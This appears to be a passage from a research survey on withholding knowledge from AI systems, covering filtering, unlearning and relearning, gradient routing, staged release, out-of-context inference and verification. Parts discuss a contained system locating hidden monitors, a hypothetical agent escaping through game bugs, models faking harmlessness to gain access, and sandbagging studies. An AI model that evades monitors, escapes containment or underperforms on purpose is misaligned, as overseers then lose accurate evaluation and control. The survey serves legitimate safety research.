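Starting strict makes mistakes easier to correct, because a team can add knowledge it left out, while current unlearning methods are poor at removing what a model has already learned. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove biology from models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They treated one finished model with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern, and then fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other articles. It predicted biology text as well as an untreated model after 50 steps, whereas a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed 350.

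In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared RMU, an unlearning method, with filters for medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU by fine-tuning took about two-thirds as many tokens as undoing document filtering, and one-thirteenth as many as undoing token replacement. RMU also did worse relative to filtering as the models grew. But before the fine-tuning attack, the RMU models were much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so a team that skipped the attack would have concluded that unlearning worked best.

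In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on the unwanted subject as uncertain as possible. Fine-tuning on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, reversed most of the effect. If a company in the example above planned to publish its model's weights, it would therefore need to apply its release rule to scores measured after a fine-tuning attack.

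There is less evidence on how well a developer can add knowledge late. Rathi and Radford based their suggestion of teaching a filtered model the missing material on the finding that a filter achieves much less if it starts late. That finding is a good argument for starting strict, since it shows that early exposure is hard to make up for. But restoring material means adding it late, and Shilov and colleagues mention research suggesting that this may work less well than including the text in pretraining.

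Maiwald and colleagues tested restoration by fine-tuning a filtered model of 3 billion parameters on the missing viral proteins. They then trained it and a never-filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral measurements held back for testing, the two models' average rank correlations differed by no more than 0.001. At 650 million parameters, restoration slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026, which was a larger change than the filter had caused. But it closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 in the loss on viral proteins.

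Adding even harmless training data can change what a model can do with a restricted subject. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. A team should therefore repeat its hazard tests after every addition, including those it considers safe.

An attacker who has the withheld text also needs few resources to add the knowledge to a model, as was the case with the protein models. Starting with strict restrictions lets the developer change course later, but it keeps the knowledge from others only while the developer controls either the weights or the text.

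### Keeping a subject in one part of a model

Training a large matched model from scratch for every combination of blocks would soon become impractically expensive, since four blocks can be combined in 16 ways and ten in 1,024. Gradient routing can produce many of these versions from a single training run. In ordinary training, any passage can change any of a model's weights. With gradient routing, developers label passages by subject and direct the changes from each labelled passage mainly to weights reserved for its subject. They can then switch off those weights to get a version of the model without that subject.

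In *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers pretrained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the training updates from a single word, "California", to one position in the model's internal activity in several layers. Words with related meanings became associated with the same position, although the researchers had not routed them.

If that happens more generally, designers may not need a complete list of restricted knowledge. They could label the examples they know about, and much of the related material would end up in the same removable part of the model. Researchers call this effect absorption.

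Shilov and colleagues measured leakage using children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They reserved a small part of a 64-million-parameter model for Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so that text could change any of the weights. After they switched off the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although it had been trained on 144 million unlabelled ones. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the model. Larger models leaked less, across sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

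Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English, and leaving labels off part of a known subject is different from overlooking a kind of danger. The Wikipedia experiment was a harder test because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. Shilov and colleagues trained the model on all these articles but labelled only those classified as biology. With the reserved part switched off, the model predicted biology worse than either of two filtered models, and it kept some of the medical and chemical knowledge that the stricter filter removed. It also took as long to relearn biology as the strictly filtered model. Its general performance was slightly worse, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the computing power.

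Roland and colleagues applied the idea to four subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for private code. They added small modules for each subject to every layer of a model. During training, a passage on virology always changed the virology module and had a 50% chance of also changing the shared weights. Because developers can switch each module on or off, one training run gives all 16 combinations. Filtering would have needed five runs to produce just the five versions that the researchers compared in detail. The model was no worse at virology with all the modules on than with only the virology module on.

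Each version's score was the fraction of training an ordinary model had completed when it predicted a subject equally well. With half the labels missing, gradient routing scored 0.60 on switched-off subjects, compared with 0.85 for models trained on filtered text. Gradient routing coped better with the missing labels, but it was far from removing the knowledge, because the model still predicted those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training.

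Roland and colleagues think much of what remains in small models is general skill with language, which models can learn from any text. In separate experiments with complete labels, the score for removed subjects fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But they measured only how well the models predicted text, and did not test whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. They also accept that a clean separation may be impossible when a restricted subject overlaps heavily with a useful one.

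### Staged access and staged learning

Developers can restrict access to a finished model in stages, based on what it can do. They choose a capability threshold, a test result at which stricter safeguards will apply, before they know whether the model will reach it. *The AGI Containment Problem* contains an early version of this idea. According to the paper, light containment would be enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for a system that had shown it could improve itself. Beyond some level of intelligence, people should stop having two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and at a still higher level they should handle even its log files with great care.

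Capability thresholds tighten limits as a system becomes more capable, while the release rule in the veterinary example loosens them as a system proves harmless. A developer may need to do both, because a model given access to more knowledge will often become more capable. The same test results could then justify both teaching the model another subject and letting fewer people use it.

Access can also depend on the user. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement, in which the public gets a model with its dangerous capabilities removed or suppressed, while approved users reach a fuller version through a closed service or an internal system. They cite 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of developers' interest in restricting some capabilities to authorised users. Roland and colleagues connect such arrangements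 with least privilege, the security principle that people should have only the permissions their task requires.

In all these schemes, the model already has the knowledge and the developer controls who can use it. In staged learning, which is rarer, the model does not acquire the knowledge until it has passed the earlier tests. The difference may not matter much for a company that keeps its weights private and worries about malicious customers, but it matters a great deal if the system itself might use the knowledge. Gradient routing does not fully solve that problem, because developers train the complete model before removing part of it.

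Roland and colleagues also tested a method closer to staged learning. They trained a base model without the four restricted subjects, froze it, and then trained a small attachment, called a LoRA adapter, on each subject. Developers could test such a base model before adding any adapters. The method worked about as well as the built-in modules at model sizes up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers warn, however, that the small amounts of specialist text they used favoured the adapters. Performance generally fell when they used several adapters together, as a team adding one subject after another would eventually need to do.

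El Feghali and colleagues also add the restricted knowledge last, but their method lets the developer publish all the weights. A secret key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of them. The researchers pretrain the model on public text so that it works in both arrangements, then train only the rearrangeable weights on private data, using the keyed arrangement. This second stage also discourages changes in the public version. After one such run, a 180-million-parameter model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. The researchers also extended the method to several levels of access.

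The method reportedly resists attempts to extract the restricted knowledge by fine-tuning, even when part of the key has leaked. But everyone who downloads the weights gets that knowledge in scrambled form. If the whole key leaks, the developer can't change the key for copies that people already have.

### Where the stages can go wrong

Tests on a small model may not show what a large one would learn from the same data. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, removing viral proteins made no statistically significant difference to predictions about mutations until the models reached 650 million parameters. A team that stopped at 150 million might have concluded from that test that the viral data was harmless. A simpler test, predicting hidden amino acids, did show a difference at every size. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did too poorly on medical exams, even without filtering, to show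 whether filtering had worked. El Feghali and colleagues used harmless tasks because their models were too small to be tested for dangerous abilities.

The usual reply, to train matched models at several sizes and extend the trend with a margin for error, works only if the trend continues. Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, and most of their results changed smoothly, but at the largest size the model meant to keep its virology knowledge scored well above the trend on virology. They had trained only one such model at that size and attribute the jump to their training settings. If a hazard score jumped like that, the team would find out only after training the large model. It would therefore be safer to train the large model on the starting set and test it again before adding anything, even if smaller models had passed with more.

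Harm could also occur before the stage meant to reveal it. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes a hypothetical, highly capable system that learns to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. The system might find these bugs too, use them to break into the computer running the game, and then discover the internet. Nobody would have given it a manual for the computer or told it that an outside world existed. Running the test creates the danger, so the team can't rely on the result to find out whether the test was safe to run.

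That paper's response is to build a container that would hold a system much more intelligent than researchers expect. Starting with little knowledge and adding it in small steps may also help, since each new model should differ only slightly from one the team has studied. A central disagreement about staging is whether small steps in knowledge produce small steps in ability. Babcock and colleagues distinguish a soft takeoff, in which capabilities increase gradually and researchers can learn about them by experiment, from a hard takeoff, in which they increase very rapidly after some critical point. Staging suits a soft takeoff, but in a hard takeoff the system could pass from harmless to dangerous within one stage.

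Each stage may also make the next stage's tests less informative. Researchers publish their tests, people discuss the results online, and a later model may be trained on both in pretraining. It could then do well because it has seen the answers, or learn what its testers look for. Developers can keep the final tasks private, replace them between rounds and filter published ones out of the training data, although a filter will miss paraphrases. Staging also gives a system that understands the procedure a reason to appear harmless, because passing gives it access to more knowledge.

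Competition gives developers a reason to shorten or skip this procedure. Training five filtered versions of a large model is the kind of burden that Babcock and colleagues expected competing teams to refuse. Roland and colleagues' modules take no more computation to train than one ordinary model, but the researchers acknowledge that putting the method into production would take considerable effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. Reducing the computation needed for training also doesn't shorten the tests, and a team in a hurry can save time by running fewer tests or adding several blocks at once.

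## Whether withheld knowledge can be worked out from what remains

Filters and staged releases keep a system ignorant of a fact only if it can't work that fact out from the text it does get. The four views disagree first about whether it can. If it can, a list of facts to omit is never enough, because designers would also have to omit everything from which those facts follow. If such inference is rare or slow, an ordinary list may work for as long as designers need it.

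### Two standards of ignorance

Under a strict standard, a system is ignorant of something only if the material it keeps carries no information about it. Information theory measures this with mutual information. Let *R* be the answer to a restricted question, with a probability for each answer it might have, and let *A* be the permitted material. *H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about *R* in bits, and *H*(*R* | *A*) is the uncertainty left after reading *A*. The strict standard requires

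$$I(R;A) = H(R) - H(R \mid A) = 0.$$

Suppose a hidden monitor runs on one of eight machines, each equally likely, so an AI system starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about the monitor's location. A maintenance log shows that four of the machines were switched off all year. That leaves four possible machines and 2 bits of uncertainty, so the log provided 1 bit of information about the monitor, even though the monitor doesn't appear in it.

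A collection can fail this standard even if every document in it passes. Suppose document *A*<sub>1</sub> contains a random digit, and document *A*<sub>2</sub> contains the last digit of that number plus a secret digit *R*. Neither document alone reveals anything about *R*, but anyone with both can recover it by subtraction. *I*(*R*; *A*<sub>1</sub>) and *I*(*R*; *A*<sub>2</sub>) are both zero, while *I*(*R*; *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>) is about 3.3 bits. A filter that scores documents one at a time would pass both.

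Hardly any real subject could meet the strict standard, which requires that the remaining knowledge carry no information about what was withheld. Ordinary biology describes the cells that viruses infect, so it carries some information about viruses. Mathematics cannot meet the standard, because its theorems follow from its axioms.

A practical standard asks only that recovery cost too much. Let *C<sub>s</sub>*(*R* | *A*) be the least effort with which system *s* could recover *R* from *A*, and let *B* be the most effort that anyone is likely to spend. The practical standard requires

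$$C_s(R \mid A) > B.$$

Much of modern cryptography relies on the gap between what can be worked out in principle and what can be worked out in practice. A public key mathematically determines its private key, but nobody knows how to calculate the private key in a reasonable time. What a system can work out in practice depends on how capable it is, as does any list of restricted knowledge.

The effort needed to rederive withheld knowledge also depends on what the system has to work with. The fine-tuning attacks on filtered models supplied the withheld text, so they measured how hard it is to teach a model the knowledge, not how hard it is for the model to rederive it without that text. A model could be easy to teach and still be unable to rederive the knowledge.

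### What a release reveals depends on the reader

Statisticians met the same difficulty when they published tables about people. In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without it. In 2006, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that, in general, no useful release can guarantee this.

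Her example involves the American radio presenter Terry Gross. Somebody who knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her exact height once someone publishes the average height of Lithuanian women from a database. This works even if Gross isn't in the database, so deleting her record would not protect her.

For a contained system, the permitted text is like the database, and anything else the system knows or later receives is like the remark about Gross. Designers therefore can't judge a document by its content alone. They can at least choose the model's training text, whereas a statistics office can't control what its readers already know.

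Dwork's remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise to a release so that including or leaving out any one record makes little difference. If databases *D* and *D*′ differ in one record, a mechanism *M* must satisfy

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set of results *S*, where a smaller *ε* gives more protection. This hides what only one record could reveal. It doesn't hide the average height, which thousands of records jointly determine and which the release exists to publish. A dangerous fact that follows from thousands of harmless documents would be equally exposed.

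### Identifying a city from distances

A language model could in principle combine hints from many documents during training and use the conclusion later, with none of the documents in its prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated the kind that matters most for filtering, where no single document contains the hidden fact. They gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337", fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between these and other cities, and then asked it questions about the coded cities.

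The geometry is easy to follow on a flat map. Put one known city at (0, 0) and another at (6, 0), in units of 100 km, and suppose the unknown city is 500 km from each. Its coordinates satisfy

$$x^2 + y^2 = 25, \qquad (x-6)^2 + y^2 = 25.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *x* = 3, so *y* is either 4 or −4. If a third known city at (0, 8) is also 500 km away, the unknown city must be at (3, 4), because (3, −4) is more than 1,200 km from (0, 8). The distance to any third city would distinguish the two points, unless that city lay on the line through the first two. Each distance could appear in a different document, and none of the documents would have to name the unknown city.

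The researchers made the actual task harder than this by adding noise to the distances and using only known cities at least 2,000 km from the coded ones, which included Paris. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden fact.

| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to infer | Result |
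|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city the code name stands for | Right name in 56% of free answers |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Weak in absolute terms, but 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models showed which of two biases they had trained on |
| Functions | Pairs of inputs and outputs | The rule, such as *x* + 14 | Correct definitions for most simple rules, trouble with more complex ones |
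| Mixture of functions | Pairs produced by two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd | The value of each variable | 80% average probability on the right value |

In the coin task, a model has to combine at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. A censor who read the flips one by one would find nothing to remove, because the evidence is spread across all of them.

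GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, which suggests that the ability to infer withheld facts may grow with scale. The researchers still thought that models of the time were unlikely to do anything dangerous this way, because realistic cases would require much more complex inference from much messier data. They had also built each dataset around one kind of hidden fact, which they repeated thousands of times.

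The base model had also already learned where Paris was, so it only had to connect a new name to that place. A model that had never learned about Paris could at best have worked out the city's coordinates.

### Evidence that models combine facts poorly

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that models often fail at much simpler inferences. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on facts about invented people. For example, one fact might give a person's year of birth, and another might say that a second person was born in the same year. Asked for the second person's year of birth, the model was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among 20 years. Training on the two facts side by side raised this only to 6%. With both facts in the prompt, the model was right every time.

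The difficulty seems to lie in finding stored facts rather than reasoning about them. When Hu and colleagues trained the model to write out the relevant facts before answering, it improved at comparing two birth years but stayed at chance when it had to recall a relationship between two people. This difficulty gives a designer only limited protection, because a model that can take notes, search documents or recall its knowledge piece by piece can move facts into its prompt, where it combines them easily.

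Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, had mixed results with GPT-4o. They trained it on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. One always answered in German, one always gave the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and one always used words beginning with vowels. They then showed the model sample replies as if they were its own and asked for its name. It could identify the German-speaking chatbot but had trouble with the others. After it saw replies full of words beginning with vowels, it became less likely to give the right name.

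The successes in *Connecting the Dots* may also have a simpler explanation than the chain of reasoning they suggest. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B and found that fine-tuning mostly added a nearly constant vector to the model's internal activity. Training such a vector directly and adding it wherever the code name appeared worked as well as fine-tuning or better. They hypothesize that the base model already represents the concept and that training finds a direction that activates it.

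If that is right, a filter that removes a concept from pretraining leaves no direction for later training to find, and the city experiment doesn't show that a model could rebuild the concept from what remains. Dangerous facts that combine familiar concepts would still be a problem. For example, a chemistry student already knows every concept in "This common reagent does the job of that controlled one." The explanation is also incomplete. The vectors that Wang and colleagues trained were very different from the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activity on "London" and its activity on the code name for London. Repeated training runs also produced vectors that differed from one another.

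### Traits in data that never mentions them

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could acquire a preference for cats from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discard any output that isn't just numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student names cats more often when asked about its favourite animal than it did before fine-tuning.

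No content filter could catch this, because the training data contains nothing about cats. If the effect were general, developers could remove every document that expresses an unwanted trait and still pass the trait on through text that another model wrote.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is not general. Most open-model experiments trained only a LoRA adapter attached to the frozen model. The adapter's rank limits how many independent changes it can make. When Nief and colleagues increased the rank, the effect rose and then fell, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect peaked at different ranks for different animals, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles.

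The surrounding prompt mattered as much. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After researchers trained a rank-32 adapter using the model's standard opening instruction, the figure was 50.4% with that instruction and 12.9% without it. Most of the effect depended on what the adapter did at the word "Qwen" in the instruction.

Nief and colleagues' experiments support a somewhat weaker claim than their paper's title. Cloud and colleagues had found the strongest and most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but its methods are not public, so Nief and colleagues could study only open models. They also tested mostly preferences for animals. But if the effect does require an adapter on frozen weights, it poses little threat to a filter on pretraining text, because pretraining changes all the weights. Developers who fine-tune with LoRA on another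 model's output would still have to worry about it.

In both accounts the data passes on a tendency, but neither group showed that a model can learn a fact about virology from lists of numbers. Reading the documents' content fails to catch the trait, but a developer could use labels that record each document's source to exclude everything a particular teacher wrote, without knowing how the trait is encoded.

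### How much the remaining text supplies

The clearest measurements of what a model can learn about a missing subject come from chess. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models to predict the next move in recorded games. They left out every game in which a check occurred, then showed the models positions in which a king was in check and the player had to respond to the threat.

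The models did surprisingly well at choosing among the legal replies, ranking the human player's move above the other legal ones in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all the replies. Another test used pairs of positions and two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second, so a model had to use information about the board to get both right. The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, got both right in 65% of pairs, and the largest, with 163 million, in 78%. Models trained on all the replies got both right in 93–97%.

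However, the models had not learned that a player in check must get out of it. In a related experiment, a 64-million-parameter model could read games with checks but was not trained to answer them. It gave about half its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. The fully trained model gave such moves 2%.

The model can learn part of the missing rule from positions without a check, because even there players may not move a king onto an attacked square or expose it by moving another piece. When Marosi and Antal also stopped training the model on positions where a move would expose the king, their estimate of what the rest of the data contributed fell by 63%, compared with 33% or 19% when they removed other positions. A designer who wants to withhold a rule may therefore also have to withhold closely related rules.

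The rest of the data contributed less, in relative terms, as the models improved. Marosi and Antal compared the odds of a legal reply in models trained on different fractions *f* of the examples, at the same level of general skill, and found that

$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot \text{odds}(0)$$

predicted the results closely. Early in training, a model with no examples had about 13% of the odds of a fully trained one. Later it had about 1.4%. If a filter misses a tenth of the examples, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.13, or about 22% of the full odds, for the earlier stage and about 11% for the later one. In the later case, nearly nine-tenths of what the model knows comes from the examples that the filter missed. For this skill, then, a leaky filter was a bigger problem than inference, and increasingly so.

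Some knowledge is hard to work out from anything else. In a standard notation for molecules, matching digits mark where a ring of atoms opens and closes. Chemistry does not dictate this convention, which helps explain why a model with no training on the closing digits gave the right one a probability of 0.0004. But two training steps after the researchers restored the missing training signal, the probability was 0.36.

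Withheld knowledge was also easy to restore in the larger experiments. Marosi and Antal withheld training on the capitals of countries from a 7-billion-parameter model, although the names stayed in the text that the model read. Starting from the final checkpoints of two runs, the model learned the capitals with 1.8% and 1.1% of the training that an untrained model needed. When the researchers tried to teach it a scrambled list that matched countries with the wrong capitals, it needed 12 times as much training as for the true list, compared with 1.3 times for an untrained model. The 7-billion-parameter model had evidently learned something that favoured the true answers, even though it could not yet produce them reliably.

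Relearning also became easier as the models improved, which makes the practical standard harder to meet. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had withstood a long fine-tuning attack, but Marosi and Antal point out that it amounted to only 0.055% of those models' pretraining. They trained a model filtered to exclude the programming language Rust for much longer, up to the equivalent of 13% of its original training tokens. After the longest run, 37% of the programs it wrote compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. Actively suppressing a subject may counter this trend, since Glarou and Jaggi found that larger models lost less permitted knowledge for the same increase in the difficulty of relearning.

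### Three frames of a falling apple

Chess models are small and their world is simple. An older dispute concerns how much a far more capable system could infer from limited data. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not the leading one. Dileep George, an AI researcher who co-founded Vicarious, disagreed with him about how much so little data can reveal.

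Part of the disagreement is about what counts as revealing a theory. Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits, but hardly any of them distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's. Over a fall of one metre, relativistic corrections to the motion are around one part in 10<sup>16</sup>, and a webcam can't resolve much better than one part in 500. The frames therefore can't show which theory is right. But Yudkowsky claimed only that Einstein's theory would be on the list of candidates, and a sufficiently powerful reasoner might get it there by working through simple mathematical laws.

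A system can list the right hypothesis without knowing that it is right. If a million theories fit the frames equally well, the system still needs about 20 bits of evidence to choose one. Whether that protects anyone depends on how easily the system can test its guesses. It can check a password by typing it in, but to check whether a mutation makes a virus more infectious, it has to test the mutation on cells or animals.

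A filtered language model also differs from Yudkowsky's observer in that it receives an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people who could have known the missing facts. These people mention consequences, warn against mistakes and choose research topics based on what they know. Working out a withheld fact from such traces should be much easier than discovering it for the first time.

### Rediscovery by experiment

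A system that can run experiments, which Babcock and colleagues thought might not need the withheld books at all, has a way round both standards. Each result adds new data, so the strict standard would have to cover everything the system will ever observe:

$$I(R; A, E_1, E_2, \ldots, E_n) = 0,$$

where *E*<sub>1</sub> to *E<sub>n</sub>* are the results of its experiments. No choice of training text can guarantee this. Designers would have to limit what the system can do, or seal it in a simulation whose laws differ from ours.

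How quickly a system could rediscover withheld knowledge depends on the subject. Computer security is among the easiest, because a system with a computer can write an attack, run it and read the error message in seconds. Virology is slower, because cells take time to grow, laboratories restrict access and suppliers question buyers. Finding the testers' monitors could be quick. If a monitor watches one of 1,024 folders and the system can check half of the remaining folders at a time, it will find the watched folder in ten tries, although a good monitor would raise the alarm after the first.

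A system that is better at research can choose the most informative experiments, and keeping notes helps it combine stored facts. But when a model trained on text from across the web makes a discovery, that shows little about whether a model could work out withheld knowledge, because it has probably read most of the related material. The relevant evidence would come from a capable model that had never read about the subject.

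### A test that would settle the matter

Models trained only on old text come close to providing evidence on whether withheld knowledge can be worked out from what remains. A cut-off date is perhaps the simplest way to define restricted knowledge, since nobody has to decide which topics are dangerous. In a post on these models, Willison repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

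A model trained on old texts can still pick up later knowledge. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They had to remove library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes that modern institutions had added to old books. An earlier model with a 1930 cut-off could still name who was American president in 1936. Teaching a model to follow instructions can also introduce modern ideas, so Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from words in the old source texts, plus a short list of function words.

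These leaks would spoil a rederivation test, because nobody could tell whether the model had inferred relativity or read about it in a footnote. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model that struggles with school science is unlikely to discover general relativity even if the remaining text contains enough to infer it. Luo and colleagues' model answered 43.3% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model answered 77.4%.

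The developers of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, have partly addressed this problem. They also released a modern twin with the same architecture and training computation, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. *Introducing talkie* announces plans for a much larger version, which would allow comparisons at more than one level of ability.

A decisive experiment would use pairs of this kind at several sizes, with and without one harmless subject. Researchers would test each filtered model immediately, then give it time to reason, take notes and run simulated experiments, without ever supplying the missing text. If *u* is the unfiltered model's score, *f*<sub>0</sub> the filtered model's first score and *f*<sub>1</sub> its score afterwards, the share of the gap that it closes by itself is

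$$\rho = \frac{f_1 - f_0}{u - f_0}.$$

With hypothetical scores of 75%, 25% and 35%, *ρ* is 0.2. The filtered models would need a control like Marosi and Antal's scrambled capitals to show that they favour the true facts over equally plausible false ones. The researchers could avoid leaks by inventing a subject, such as a fictional chemistry with consistent laws, and writing all the text about it. They would then know exactly which facts followed from the remaining text, although an invented subject might be tidier than a real one.

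Marosi and Antal ran the closest experiment to this one, but they measured what small chess models picked up in training and how fast larger models relearned, rather than giving a filtered model time and tools to work out what it was missing. If *ρ* stayed near zero as models became more capable, designers could keep using lists and concentrate on controlling the withheld text. If it rose steadily, they would have to treat every list as valid only up to a certain level of ability, and test for that level before giving each new model the same text.

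## Whether anyone can check that the restriction has held

The four views also differ on whether anyone can tell that a system lacks the knowledge its designers meant to withhold. Staged evaluation depends on this most, because each decision to add knowledge rests on the previous round of tests. Supporters of filtering can accept a rough answer, since a filter that removes most of a subject still slows an attacker down. Those who limit channels would rather inspect cables and files than work out what a model knows. If nobody can check, Bishop's objection to the consciousness test applies even if the list of restricted knowledge is perfect, because the examiner still couldn't be sure that the machine lacked that knowledge.

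Pittman and Hanks pointed out that containment makes checking harder, because the barrier around a system also separates it from the instruments meant to examine it. They treated how much the barrier lets through as a serious issue. If it blocks all questions, the testers learn nothing, but a long interview teaches the system about its interviewers.

Developers of a language model face less of a barrier, since they hold its weights and can copy, question and retrain it as often as they like. They can check whether the restriction has held by asking the model questions and studying its answers, or by examining its training data, its internal activity and how fast it learns.

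### Questions put to the system

A model may fail to answer a question about something it has learned. Luo and colleagues asked several models trained on old text about historical events. One of them, talkie, gave fully correct answers for 2.9% of the events before its 1930 cut-off. After its developers trained it to hold a conversation, the figure rose to 34.5%. That training used old encyclopedias among other books, so it may have added some facts, but most of the gain probably came from learning how to answer. Someone who tested only the earlier version would have greatly underestimated what the model had stored.

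A model can also answer correctly without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the public multiple-choice test they used, where random guessing scores 25%. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%, so a model that knew no biology could score almost as well as one that had read the material.

They built two stricter tests from the same questions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. For the second, they didn't show the model the options. Instead, they measured the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, corrected for length, and counted the most likely one as its choice. They dropped questions that make no sense unless the model can see every option, such as those with the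 option "all of the above", which left 1,076.

Even on a well-made test, a model that lacks the restricted knowledge may score above chance. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave language models the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first published figure for US economic growth was above 2%. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing gives 0.5. Models whose training data could not have included most of the outcomes scored as high as 0.64, apparently because they associated some dates and eras with growth.

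A second set of questions, on whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, worked even less well. One set of models that couldn't know the answers scored 0.79 on 31 items, and the researchers could not explain how. They concluded that testers should give the same questions to a suspect model and to models that cannot know the answers, then compare the results. Six of seven modern models did better than the comparison models on the growth questions. For a filtered subject such as virology, this method requires a second model that has certainly never read about the subject. Training one is expensive, and testers would also have to verify that it lacks the knowledge.

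Asking a question can disclose what the designers are withholding. Luo and colleagues described each event to the model before asking what it was and when it took place, so any model that understood the question learned that the event had happened. They allowed for this by giving credit only for correct information that went beyond the description. The disclosure does little harm when the subject is history and each question goes to a fresh copy of the model. But a tester who asks "Have you noticed the monitor on the mail server?" tells the system that the mail server has a monitor. The tester should put such a question only to a copy that will be erased afterwards.

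Models also assess their own knowledge poorly. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) examines models that have to forecast past events using only information from before a given date. It argues that instructions to ignore later information fail because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is later. It proposes having software check each claim in an answer and make the model try again if one relies on later information. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which telling a model to ignore certain knowledge left a 52% gap between its behaviour and that of a model without that knowledge.

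### Models that recognise tests or underperform

Testers usually assume that a model is trying to answer. If it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, it will appear to lack knowledge that it has. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that leading models already have many of the abilities this requires. They can show awareness that they are being evaluated, behave differently during evaluations, and lower their performance to resemble a weaker system.

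In the paper, a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions while the rest were harmless, and a blue team had to identify the underperformers. The blue team did worse than chance. It improved when it could also train the models, but it still misjudged three of the five. Five models are too few to show whether its methods were better or worse than tossing a coin, which would misjudge three or more half the time.

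Part of the difficulty, according to *Propensities Please* (2026), is that testers have to measure underperformance against what the model could have done, which they may not know. The researchers told a model that its developers would modify it if it scored high on a dangerous-capability test, and that it should secretly do badly. They counted a wrong answer as sandbagged only if a second language model read the full transcript and judged the mistake deliberate. This is a careful standard for an experiment in which the researchers supplied the motive, but it is harder to apply to a contained system, because the transcript may not show why the system gave a wrong answer.

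Psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be exaggerating an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at about chance, so anyone who scores well below chance must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and a guesser would score 17 or fewer only about 4% of the time. A score of 5 would be strong evidence of knowledge.

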